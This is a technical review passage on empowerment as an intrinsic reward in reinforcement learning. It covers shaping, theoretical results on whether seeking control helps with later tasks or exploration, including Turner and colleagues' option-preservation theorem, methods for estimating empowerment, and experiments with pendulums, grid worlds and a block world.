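A shaped bonus can influence only the course of learning. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimated returns for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that giving the agent a shaped reward has the same effect on its learning as leaving the reward alone and starting the table at the potentials. For a broad class of policies, agents trained in these two ways behave identically.

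Shaping by empowerment is therefore an initial guess that states with more control are worth more. A good guess gives the agent a head start. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the task, and Ng and colleagues suggested approximating it. For a grid world in which moves succeed 80% of the time, they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it had already collected. These potentials made learning faster.

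Using the numbers in the table above, the ideal potential would give a shaped reward of 0 for each step from the junction towards the goal and −0.39 for each step spent waiting, so the agent could tell which action was better after a single step. The empowerment potential penalises the agent by 3 units for entering the corridor but by only 0.3 for each step spent waiting, so an agent that has not yet connected the corridor with the goal has a reason to stay at the junction. Enough experience will correct this mistake, but the agent may learn the task more slowly than it would have with no bonus.

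A plain control bonus might lead the agent to avoid an irreversible step that the task reward treats as harmless. Shaping the bonus removes this lasting reason to keep options open. The best policy then preserves control only where the task reward already makes that worthwhile, even if the control would have been useful for another task later.

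## Mathematical results on whether seeking control helps with later tasks and exploration

Control that an agent does not need for its present task may still be useful for a later one. The AI Empowerment Hypothesis rests largely on this idea, but Salge and colleagues did not establish when maximising empowerment would help with a task not yet specified. Ji and colleagues have since proved that it helps in a world with finitely many states, under conditions that exclude many ordinary tasks.

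### Empowerment as a radius

From a starting state $s_0$, each policy produces some probability distribution over the future state $S_+$. The set of all these distributions, $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$, describes the futures within the agent's reach. Suppose an observer must forecast the future state with a single distribution $q$, without knowing which policy the agent will follow. If the policy in fact produces the distribution $p$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the error of the forecast in bits:

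$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment equals the worst-case error of the best forecast:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Geometrically, this is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every reachable future, with the best forecast at its centre. At the junction with four corridors, the best forecast gives each room a probability of 1/4. The error is then $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits whichever room the agent heads for, and this is the junction's empowerment if we ignore the time spent in the corridors.

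A state that is central in this sense need not be in the middle of the map. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a 5-by-5 grid, and a key at the top let it into areas it could not otherwise enter. With potential empowerment as its only reward, the agent walked up the hallway, took the key and then went to the centre of the grid. Taking the key did not add to the states the agent could eventually reach, because it could have fetched the key later from any square. But holding the key made some states quicker to reach, which is enough to raise empowerment when the discount factor is below 1.

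Potential empowerment can also be expressed as time saved. Suppose the agent repeatedly tries to reach one room from the junction. It needs four attempts on average if it picks a corridor at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right corridor. The difference in logarithms, $\log_2 4 - \log_2 1$, is again 2 bits. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment always equals the average saving of this kind under the best set of skills.

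This explains why doorways tend to have high empowerment. From a doorway, committing to left or right quickly takes the agent to quite different places. Ji and colleagues tested this on 8-by-8 grids divided in two by a wall with one opening. At $\gamma = 0.95$, empowerment was highest at the opening, whether it was in the middle of the wall or in a corner. At $\gamma = 0.5$, when the future state is on average only one step away, a corner opening no longer stood out, and empowerment was highest in the middle of each half.

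### What the agent gains when a task arrives

To connect empowerment with performance, Ji and colleagues consider an agent at $s_0$ with a set of skills that it learned without any task reward. A task then arrives in the form of a random reward for each state, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. An agent with only one skill would gain nothing on average, so the expected reward of the best skill, $J$, measures what the agent gains from having a choice. They prove that

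$$J \;\ge\; 0.34\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that carries out the skills. Each bit of effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least 0.34 units of expected reward. If the skills are the best possible ones for $s_0$, the same guarantee holds for each bit of potential empowerment.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that picking the best skill is at least as good as choosing between one particular skill and the average of all skills, and that the expected gain from this simpler choice grows with the distance between that skill's future and the average future. The second shows that skills can carry much information only if their futures lie far from the average. Skills that carry much information therefore give some expected gain to an agent that can choose among them.

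The guarantee is often far below the true value. For two rooms that the agent can reach with certainty, it gives 0.34, while the expected reward of the better room is 0.80. For 16 rooms, it gives 1.4, while the true value is 7.1. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in their own calculations. The bound became looser as the number of outcomes grew, and tighter as the agent's control over a fixed set of outcomes increased.

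The theorem also assumes the agent is already at $s_0$ when the task arrives and can tell at once which skill suits the task. The calculation leaves out any task reward the agent gives up while travelling to $s_0$ or waiting there.

### Where more empowerment brings no more benefit

A lower bound does not guarantee that the state with more empowerment is the better place to wait. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two rooms with certainty. From the second, it can aim for any of three rooms but reaches the chosen one only 77% of the time, and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. The first state has more empowerment, but the second gives a higher expected reward.

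That particular reversal depends on a detail of the set-up. Ji and colleagues make the variance of the rewards equal to the number of states, so that splitting a state in two does not affect the result. The three rooms therefore have more variable rewards than the two, which makes choosing among them more valuable. With equal variances the reversal just disappears, but a success rate of 80% brings it back:

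| Rooms within reach | Empowerment | Expected best reward, variance equal to number of rooms | Expected best reward, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, always reached | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3, reached 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

The two measures give different results because empowerment penalises unreliability more heavily. A switch that fails one time in ten loses almost half its empowerment, but the expected benefit of being able to choose its position falls by only a fifth. A bonus for empowerment therefore favours a few reliable options over more options that are slightly unreliable, even when the larger set would serve the agent better.

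In continuous worlds, the gap between empowerment and its benefit for later tasks can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent can move a robot's fingertip to any of 1,024 distinguishable points, all within a millimetre of a common centre. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this agent has 9.9 bits of empowerment under Ji and colleagues' formula. But if the task reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, the choice of point can't change the expected reward by more than 0.002 units. With a continuum of points, empowerment is infinite and the benefit is still negligible. The earlier guarantee does not apply because it assumes that neighbouring states have independent rewards, whereas in a physical task nearby positions usually have similar rewards. Researchers had already noticed that empowerment can become infinite in continuous spaces and proposed remedies, but they had not connected the problem to later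 tasks.

The guarantee also requires rewards to vary equally in every direction, so that the task is as likely to depend on one feature of the world as on another. If some features matter less, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where it varies least, and it can shrink to zero. For any number of rooms $K$, Ji and colleagues construct a world in which the agent has $\gamma\log_2 K$ bits of empowerment but gets no benefit from its skills. This happens, for example, if the reward varies from task to task but is always the same in all $K$ rooms. A more realistic example is a household robot with excellent control over a panel of light switches and clumsy control over a stove. If most of its tasks involve cooking, it should wait by the stove, but it would go to the switches if it maximised only empowerment.

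Ji and colleagues consider the hypothesis true of finite worlds with no preferred states but false in general, and they call their work a partial answer to it. Even in those worlds, their result is weaker than the hypothesis suggests, because it guarantees a minimum benefit at each state but does not rank the states correctly.

### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how often the best policy for a task keeps options open when it gets no bonus for doing so.

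An agent at a fork can go left to a single room or right to a hall with three rooms. It can stay in any room for good but cannot return to the fork. If only the long-run average reward counts, and the rewards of the four rooms are independent draws from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times out of four.

The theorem does not depend on a particular distribution of rewards. Any reward function can be changed by reassigning the same rewards to different states. If the places where the agent can end up on the right include a copy of those on the left, at least as many of these reassignments favour right as favour left. This is because, whenever the left room is strictly best, swapping its reward with that of its counterpart on the right makes right strictly best, so every assignment that favours left has its own partner that favours right.

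For the game *Pac-Man*, this means that most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of final situations reachable. A second version of the theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires the two sets of options to match more closely, including in the steps along the way.

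Turner and colleagues measure options with a quantity they call POWER, which is the reward per step that an agent could obtain from a state by acting optimally, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of $K$ rooms and stay there, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Its POWER is then the expected maximum of $K$ draws, $K/(K+1)$:

| Rooms within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
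|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

Each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit of empowerment, but going from 8 rooms to 16 adds less than a third as much POWER as going from one room to two. When rewards have an upper limit, as here, an empowerment bonus keeps growing as options are added, even after extra options have almost stopped being useful.

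Turner and colleagues also criticise empowerment for counting only the state at the end of the horizon. In one of their examples, an agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently, while in another the earlier choice restricts the later one. Empowerment is the same in both examples at every horizon, but if one intermediate state and one later state are rewarded, only the agent in the first example can be sure of collecting both rewards. They suggest that defining empowerment over whole trajectories might fix this.

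### Useful for many goals, wrong for one

These results do not show that having more options is a good reward for an agent that already has a task. Going right at the fork is better for most ways of assigning the rewards, but if the designer has put the treasure in the room on the left, the agent should go left, and the three rooms on the right are worth nothing to it.

The value of a state under the task reward already includes whatever its options contribute to the task. When the best route runs through the hall, the optimal policy goes there and takes the right door without a bonus. An empowerment bonus counts the useful options a second time and also rewards options that are useless for the task. If its weight is high enough, as in the junction example, the agent never leaves the hall.

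Moving towards more options can be a mistake for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. The northern route reaches every destination that the north-eastern one does, but takes longer, so it is optimal only when the one additional destination is the best of all.

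The case for rewarding control is therefore reasonable before the task is known, but much weaker afterwards. Even before the task is known, the case depends on how typical the later tasks are. Turner and colleagues count every reassignment of rewards equally, and Ji and colleagues draw each state's reward independently, so both treat all states alike. Turner and colleagues point out that designers do not choose tasks that way.

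Both results also count options that the agent may not know about. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states and an astronomically large set of actions. From the first state, half of the actions lead to one place and half to another. From the second, one action leads to a third place, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The second state has more POWER, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice the first state gives it more choice. Such an agent needs to explore, and whether a reward for control would make it do so is a separate question.

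### The alarm machine

Viteri and colleagues built their alarm environment to answer that question. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but the machine does not reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. Later steps alternate between the display and the alarm, and the agent can hear the alarm in both modes. When the display is on, the agent's buttons determine the digit it shows and a fair coin determines its colour.

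Viteri and colleagues compare what two policies learn by asking whether the record of one could be simulated from the record of the other. An agent that inspected can simulate the record of one that played. It knows how the display works, so it can imagine pressing buttons, choose the colours by coin flip and copy what it heard from the alarm. An agent that played cannot simulate the inspection's answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its error in reproducing the answer is $(1-s)/2$ in the worst possible world, however long it waits. Inspecting therefore gives strictly more information than playing.

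An agent that maximises empowerment always plays. The agent has one bit of empowerment when the display is on and the horizon ends at a display step. In every other case after startup, it has none. The long-run average is $(1-s)/2$ bits per step, which is highest when the agent never inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove that always playing also maximises empowerment for every discount factor between 0 and 1 and every fixed horizon.

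Adding information gain at equal weight would not help, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the display yields about 50 bits of discounted empowerment, while the agent has only 2 bits to learn in total.

The agent is attracted to the display by the digit, which it controls perfectly and already understands. A screen of static, by contrast, attracts an agent through its randomness.

The standard of comparison is strict because it requires a good answer in every possible world. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that first rings at the first alarm step, 1/8 to one that first rings at the second, and so on. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent that chose to play puts the chance of a later ring at about 0.1%. On average it ends up with almost no uncertainty, and it is badly wrong only in worlds where the alarm rings very late. However, the reward never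 takes the alarm into account, so the agent's choice to play does not depend on what it learns about the alarm. It would skip the inspection just as readily if the alarm were silent in play mode.

A reward for control may indirectly reward learning, because information often increases control. Salge and colleagues cite a supporting result by Capdepuy: average empowerment cannot fall, and may rise, when an agent can distinguish more situations. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and the agent does not know which one turns it on. If both wirings are equally likely, the agent cannot use its choice of button to predict whether the lamp will be lit, so its empowerment, calculated from its own beliefs, is zero. Once it knows the wiring, its empowerment is 1 bit.

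The alarm machine removes this incentive in two ways. Learning about the alarm would not let the agent control anything, and Viteri and colleagues calculate empowerment from the true workings of each possible world, so the agent's ignorance never lowers it. Their proof covers only action sequences fixed in advance and judged by the final observation, which leaves open whether the result holds for other forms of empowerment, such as those in which each action can depend on the latest observation.

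Skill learning can fail in a similar way. *Diversity Is All You Need* is a widely used method that rewards skills for reaching states from which an observer could identify the skill, and for varying their actions. Viteri and colleagues show that in a separate five-state world, where one action reveals an unknown bit, every set of skills that maximizes this reward takes that action at most half the time.

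*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) instead stresses how closely empowerment resembles information seeking. It compares empowerment with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act partly to reduce their uncertainty, and notes that both involve maximising a mutual information. This resemblance is a poor guide to behaviour, because the agent in the alarm machine must choose between empowerment and information.

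#### Incentives and training

These proofs describe the policy of an agent that maximises the reward perfectly. Viteri and colleagues distinguish this policy from the agent's behaviour during training. An agent in training might try the inspection many times before it settled on playing, so its training data would contain the answers. The usefulness of that data depends on whether the agent faces the same machine each time and keeps what it has learned. A reward that favours inspection also doesn't ensure that a learning algorithm will find the policy that inspects. Proofs of this kind can show that a reward gives an agent no lasting reason to explore, but measuring how much it explores during training requires experiments.

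### Which rewards for information avoid the failure

Viteri and colleagues apply the same test to four rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs. The first is information gain, defined earlier. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, the absolute reward adds up the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. All four lead the agent to inspect the alarm machine for any discount factor below 1.

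Without discounting, information gain and the Brier reward no longer favour inspection. Over an unlimited time, every policy earns an expected total of 2 bits of information gain and a Brier total of 2/3, because an agent that plays learns the same amount on average, only later. The preference for inspection returns if the agent adds up rewards over only a fixed number of steps.

A second example exposes a weakness in the other two. The agent must discover four unknown bits, which makes 16 possible worlds. It can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. The undiscounted totals are:

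| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour learning less, without discounting and for any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. These rewards measure how far the agent's beliefs move, and several small movements can add up to more than one large one. The expected totals of information gain and the Brier reward depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end, so the agent cannot increase them by learning in smaller steps.

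Viteri and colleagues prove a general guarantee for these two. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each of them a nonzero probability. If one policy is strictly more informative than another, it always has the higher undiscounted total. The guarantee does not cover the alarm machine, because the alarm could ring at infinitely many different times. It also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly, by Bayes' rule, over a list of worlds that includes the true one. Practical methods only approximate this, for example with neural networks.

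Viteri and colleagues also define a score that prefers the more informative policy in any set of worlds, finite or infinite, but prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. In a small planning study, they compared a simplified version with the Brier reward on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. Policies chosen for three steps of interaction had to provide enough information to reproduce what other policies would observe in four steps. The simplified score did better in 18 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because they designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and their approach never beat the Brier reward in an earlier benchmark.

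## Estimating empowerment, and experiments where it is the only reward

The results so far assume that the empowerment of a state is known. Researchers can calculate it exactly only in small environments. In larger ones they use estimates, which go wrong in different ways. An agent rewarded with an estimate will seek states whose empowerment is overestimated as well as states where it is high.

### Exact calculation and sampling

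When a world has few states and its transition probabilities are known, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from which the solution of the combined Bellman equation borrowed its alternating steps. It gives every action sequence $a$ a weight $\omega(a)$, starting with equal weights, and repeats two steps:

$$p(s') \leftarrow \sum_a \omega(a)\,P(s'\mid s,a), \qquad \omega(a) \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\,\omega(a)\,2^{D(a)}$$

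The first step averages the outcomes of all sequences under the current weights. $D(a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the outcomes of sequence $a$ from that average, so the second step gives more weight to sequences with unusual outcomes. $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose three of four sequences lead to one cell and the fourth leads to another. With equal weights, the mutual information between the choice of sequence and the final cell is 0.81 bits. The divergence is 0.42 bits for each of the three sequences and 2 bits for the fourth. After one update, the three have a weight of 1/6 each and the fourth has 1/2. The two cells are then equally likely, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit, which is the empowerment. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one update is enough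 in any deterministic world. The final weight of a sequence is inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state.

The method is exact if the transition probabilities are right, but the number of operations per update grows as $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. With five actions, five steps and a grid of 400 cells, each update takes 500 million operations. Adding a single box that can be in any cell raises the number of states to about 160,000 and multiplies the number of operations by 160,000.

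In deterministic worlds, it takes less computation to try only some of the action sequences and count the different outcomes. Salge and colleagues did this for an agent with 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, sampling 1,000 of the roughly 15 quadrillion possible sequences at random. The estimate can only be too low, and it falls furthest below the true value where outcomes are hard to find by chance. If ten outcomes are equally likely under random actions, 100 samples will almost certainly find them all, giving the correct 3.3 bits. If 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% lead to each of the other nine, 100 samples find fewer than seven outcomes on average, which gives about 2.7 bits. The estimate therefore favours states whose options are easy to reach. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an option that many sequences lead to is harder to lose.

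### Guessing the actions from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende wanted a method that would work from images without known transition probabilities. They start from the other way of writing mutual information, as the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. The agent chooses its own distribution of actions, so it can calculate the first part. The second requires the probability of each action sequence given the state it led to. They train a neural network, the decoder $q$, to estimate that probability from past experience, and use its guess in place of the true value:

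$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid S',s)\big]$$

The difference between the two sides is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It can't be negative, so the right-hand side is a lower bound, known as the variational lower bound.

For the switch that fails one time in ten, a decoder that correctly puts the chance that the lamp's position matches the action at 90% gives the full 0.53 bits. An untrained decoder that always answers 50% gives zero, and an overconfident one that answers 99% gives 0.32 bits.

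Training alternates between the decoder and a second network that proposes action sequences and is trained to favour those the decoder can recover from the outcome. A further output learns to predict each state's empowerment directly. Computation grows linearly with the number of actions and steps. The formula is a lower bound on empowerment, but the final estimate comes from a fitted network and can exceed the true value.

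To check the method, Mohamed and Rezende compared it with Blahut–Arimoto in three layouts of at most 400 states, giving their networks only images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both methods found that empowerment peaked in the middle of an open room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors of a two-room layout. In the two-room layout, the correlation with the exact values was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90, which suggests that the networks ranked the cells correctly but got the scale slightly wrong. A wrong scale is harmless when empowerment is the only reward, but when a task reward is added, it has the same effect as a different bonus weight.

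### Gaussian channels

For robots and other physical systems, an alternative is to assume that the final state depends linearly on the actions, with Gaussian noise added. Empowerment then has a formula:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i p_i \le P}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\big(1+\sigma_i(s)\,p_i\big)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the system amplifies the $i$-th independent pattern of actions relative to the noise. $P$ is the total power available for actions, and $p_i$ is the share given to pattern $i$. The best allocation gives power to the most strongly amplified patterns first. With a single pattern and $p = 1$, an amplification of 3 gives 1 bit and an amplification of 15 gives 2 bits.

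Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derive the amplification from the equations of motion. They follow the path the system would take if the agent did nothing and calculate how a small push at each moment would change the final state. This method assumes weak actions, small noise and known equations. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, drop the assumption that the equations are known. Their networks learn the amplification at each state, together with a representation of states and actions in which the effect of actions on the final state is approximately linear.

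The approximation is poor where a small change in action has an abrupt effect, as when a foot either touches the ground or misses it. The number of bits also depends on how much noise the designer assumes. With less noise the agent can tell more outcomes apart, and with no noise the formula gives infinity.

Zhao and colleagues compared their estimates with those of four earlier methods. For a ball in a box, all five methods estimated high empowerment in the middle and low empowerment near the walls. For a pendulum, only the estimates from their method and from Karl and colleagues' method resembled the reference, which peaks at the upright position. The reference is a Gaussian approximation over three time steps, so the comparison favours a method built on the same assumption.

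### Skills and contrasts

Methods that learn skills apply the variational bound to the skill's label $z$ instead of the actions. A network called the discriminator tries to identify the skill from the starting state and a later one, and the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, note that this lower bound is exact when the discriminator gives the true probability of each skill. They also prove that the best skills and the associated representations can ignore features that the agent cannot influence, such as the colour of a maze's walls.

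*Variational Intrinsic Control*, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, used this idea to estimate closed-loop empowerment, because a skill can respond to what happens along the way. *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN) fixes the distribution of skills in advance and trains only the policy and the discriminator. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS) trains a network to predict in the reverse direction, from skill to outcome, and compares that prediction with the average over all skills.

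These methods measure effective empowerment, so the result matches a state's potential empowerment only if training has found the best skills for that state. With $K$ equally likely skills, the result also can't exceed $\log_2 K$, or 5.6 bits for 50 skills, however many outcomes the agent can reach. In continuous worlds, skills can reach this ceiling too easily. Garg and colleagues point out that in a deterministic world, 50 deterministic skills whose paths never share a state after the start score about 5.6 bits even if the paths are very close together. They therefore add a little noise to every action so that nearby paths overlap.

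Contrastive methods train a network to tell real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched ones. In the most common version, the network has to pick out one real pair from among $N$ mismatched ones. If it always succeeds, the empowerment estimate reaches its maximum of $\log_2(N+1)$ bits. With seven mismatched pairs, the estimate is at most 3 bits, even for an agent with 10 bits of control.

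The Donsker–Varadhan bound removes this ceiling. It takes the average score $T$ of real pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of $e^T$ over mismatched pairs. A few rare pairs with high scores can dominate the second average, and a small sample will often miss them, so the calculation subtracts too little. If the network gives real pairs a score of 100 and the sampled mismatched pairs all score 0, the estimate is 100 natural units, or 144 bits.

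### Estimating from recorded data

All the learning methods above were designed for agents that can try things out. Garg and colleagues wanted to estimate potential empowerment from a fixed set of recordings of an agent following an unknown policy. This is hard because the recordings show what the agent did but not which skill it was carrying out.

For each of 50 skills, the method learns to predict which states the skill would lead to. It trains the prediction from each state to match a mixture of the present state, with weight $1-\gamma$, and the distribution predicted from the next state, with weight $\gamma$. It can therefore learn from single recorded steps, even if no recorded trajectory follows the skill. At the same time, it changes the skills so that their predicted futures become easier to tell apart, and a penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones.

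No exact values exist for the simulated robots they used, so Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They adapted four existing methods to recorded data and compared the maps for a four-legged robot, the "ant", in a maze and in an arena with a ball:

| Method | Quantity it estimates | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Control through 50 skills | 5.6 bits | Peaks at the maze's junctions and around the ball |
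| DADS, adapted | Control through 15 skills | 3.9 bits | At the ceiling almost everywhere |
| Contrastive, mismatched pairs from the recordings | Information in one recorded action | None fixed | Noisy, showing only coarse trends |
| Contrastive, mismatched actions from a learned policy | Information in one action | 3 bits with seven mismatched actions | No usable map |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Information in one action | None | Virtually unbounded |

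The comparison gives reason to distrust the adapted methods on recorded data, but it does not measure the new method's accuracy. Three of the four also estimate how much a single action reveals under the recorded behaviour, and even a perfect estimate of that can differ from potential empowerment.

The new method can also fail if the penalty for departing from the recordings is too strong. In one set of short recordings, the ant almost always dribbled the ball when near it. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, all the skills dribbled there too, and the map showed a low point at the ball instead of a peak. Usable penalties spanned about a factor of ten.

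### How an error becomes an incentive

When empowerment estimates are only plotted in a paper, random errors partly cancel out in the overall pattern. But an agent that maximises the estimate seeks the highest one, where the error is likely to be positive. Suppose 100 states all have 3 bits of empowerment, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will be about 4.25 bits on average, and the agent will go to that state although it offers no more control than the others.

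Overestimating empowerment can do a lot of harm because the agent collects the excess bonus at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus weight of 0.1, an overestimate of 1.25 bits adds 12.5 units of discounted reward if the agent stays in that state forever, more than the 10 units for reaching the goal in the junction example.

Each kind of error distorts behaviour differently. A map at its maximum everywhere gives the agent no reason to prefer any state. An unbounded estimate can outweigh the task reward at almost any bonus weight. A robot rewarded according to the map with the hole would avoid the ball, even if its task was to push it.

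An agent that keeps learning will visit states whose empowerment it overestimates and can correct the estimate there, but it has little reason to visit states whose empowerment it underestimates. With recorded data and a fixed estimator, experience corrects neither kind of error. Garg and colleagues later keep their estimator fixed when they use it as a bonus.

Zhao and colleagues compare their estimate with Mohamed and Rezende's lower-bound method on a pendulum that the agent sees only through images. The lower-bound method did not assign a high value to the upright position, so it did not reward the agent for balancing there. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues did, and an agent trained on it swung the pendulum up and kept it upright.

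Even an accurate estimate of empowerment may discourage an action that a task needs. Garg and colleagues tracked their estimate as a robot arm moved a block. It rose when the gripper took hold, fell once the block was in the air, because the gripper then had to stay closed to keep control, and rose again as the arm set the block down. An agent rewarded with this estimate at every step would therefore have a reason not to lift blocks.

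### Balancing without a task reward

The best-known experiments with no task reward involve balancing a pole. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) were among the first to do this in a continuous world. According to Salge and colleagues, the agent in that study learned a local model of a pendulum's motion with Gaussian processes and estimated empowerment by random sampling. At each step, it took the action that led to the highest estimate.

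Tiomkin and colleagues repeated the task with a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Although the agent looked only half a second ahead, it got the pendulum to the top after about 13 seconds of swinging and then kept it there with tiny corrections. The same method balanced a pole on a moving cart. It also raised a double pendulum from hanging to upright using its only motor, which sits at the joint between the two links.

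They explain that maximising empowerment leads to the states most sensitive to the agent's actions. Gravity amplifies every push near the top, but pulls the pendulum back at the bottom. For a one-metre pendulum with its weight at the tip, a tap that changes its angular velocity by 0.1 radians per second changes the angle half a second later by about 0.07 radians at the top and 0.03 at the bottom. The agent can therefore bring about a wider range of outcomes from the top.

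Zhao and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pole on a cart with their empowerment estimate as its only reward, and compared it with agents rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright. The empowerment agent learned about as fast and ended up about as good as an agent rewarded at every step for the pole's angle. They also kept a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, standing for episodes of 200 steps, whereas random actions made it fall.

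### Grid worlds and building

Mohamed and Rezende estimated empowerment over a horizon of five steps, for agents that received images of small simulated worlds. As on Klyubin and colleagues' grid, empowerment was higher near a box that the agent could push and lower near a fixed one. In two rooms separated by a locked door, it was highest near the key until the agent picked the key up, and then highest near the door.

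In another world, lava flowed into a maze and would eventually fill it. At each step, the agent chose the action that gave the highest expected empowerment immediately afterwards. This led it to build a wall across the entrance to a corridor, and it survived. In a continuous world where a predator chased the agent, empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

Salge and colleagues let an agent rebuild its world more freely. Their block world resembled the game *Minecraft*, and the agent could pick up, place and destroy blocks. It knew exactly how the world worked, and its empowerment counted only the places it could reach. They gave the same controller three different bodies and let each take 1,000 actions in a space of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks:

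- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and built staircases to the upper levels. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about step 700, after which it stayed near the top of its staircase.
- An agent that could not climb usually left the ground as it was. A hole would have trapped it. Its estimate nevertheless counted the places it could have dug down to, so it was credited with options it never used.
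- A flying agent removed blocks from the middle of the space, since they only got in its way.

The climbing and flying agents each had more empowerment in the world they had built than in the other's.

Salge and colleagues then added lava that killed the agent on contact. In one world, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from a larger area, and the agent usually built a bridge across within 50 steps. In another, lava gradually spread over the ground, and the agent built an island, dug a covered cave or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It survived in all of about 50 trials, even though it received no penalty for dying. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, but an agent with only that penalty would have had no reason to dig tunnels or build bridges.

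### Where control and the task coincide

In all these experiments, the behaviour that an observer would call success also gives the agent control. Zhao and colleagues say that empowerment stabilises a pole because the two objectives coincide. They use this as a test, treating an estimator that fails to favour the upright position as faulty. Such an experiment can show that an estimate is accurate, but it can't also provide independent evidence that empowerment is a good substitute for a task reward.

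Whether maximising empowerment produces useful behaviour depends on the task. A crane carrying a load has much the same dynamics as a pole on a cart, but its operator wants the load to hang still. If the motor were strong enough, an agent that maximised empowerment would try to swing the load up and balance it above the crane. The hopper's usual task is to move forward, which it does not achieve by standing in place. The flying agent's behaviour would be harmful if someone wanted to keep the blocks.

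Most tasks need a working agent, so survival is the most general case in which empowerment and task reward agree. The lava and predator experiments are therefore better evidence than the pendulum that empowerment can help with other tasks. They don't show what the agent would do if finishing the task meant giving up control.

### Experiments with people

People may also seek control for its own sake. Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied players who combined objects to make new ones. According to Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Brändle's team measured empowerment by whether players made objects useful for creating further objects, and found that it helped explain how adults explored the game. This measure concerns what an object makes possible later, so it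 is closer to potential empowerment than to the control a player exercises at one moment.

Yiu and colleagues tested control and variety separately. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. Each machine had three slots of different sizes. The first machine always produced the same size of star, the second produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. If the three slots are the available actions, the second machine gives 1.58 bits of empowerment and the other two give none.

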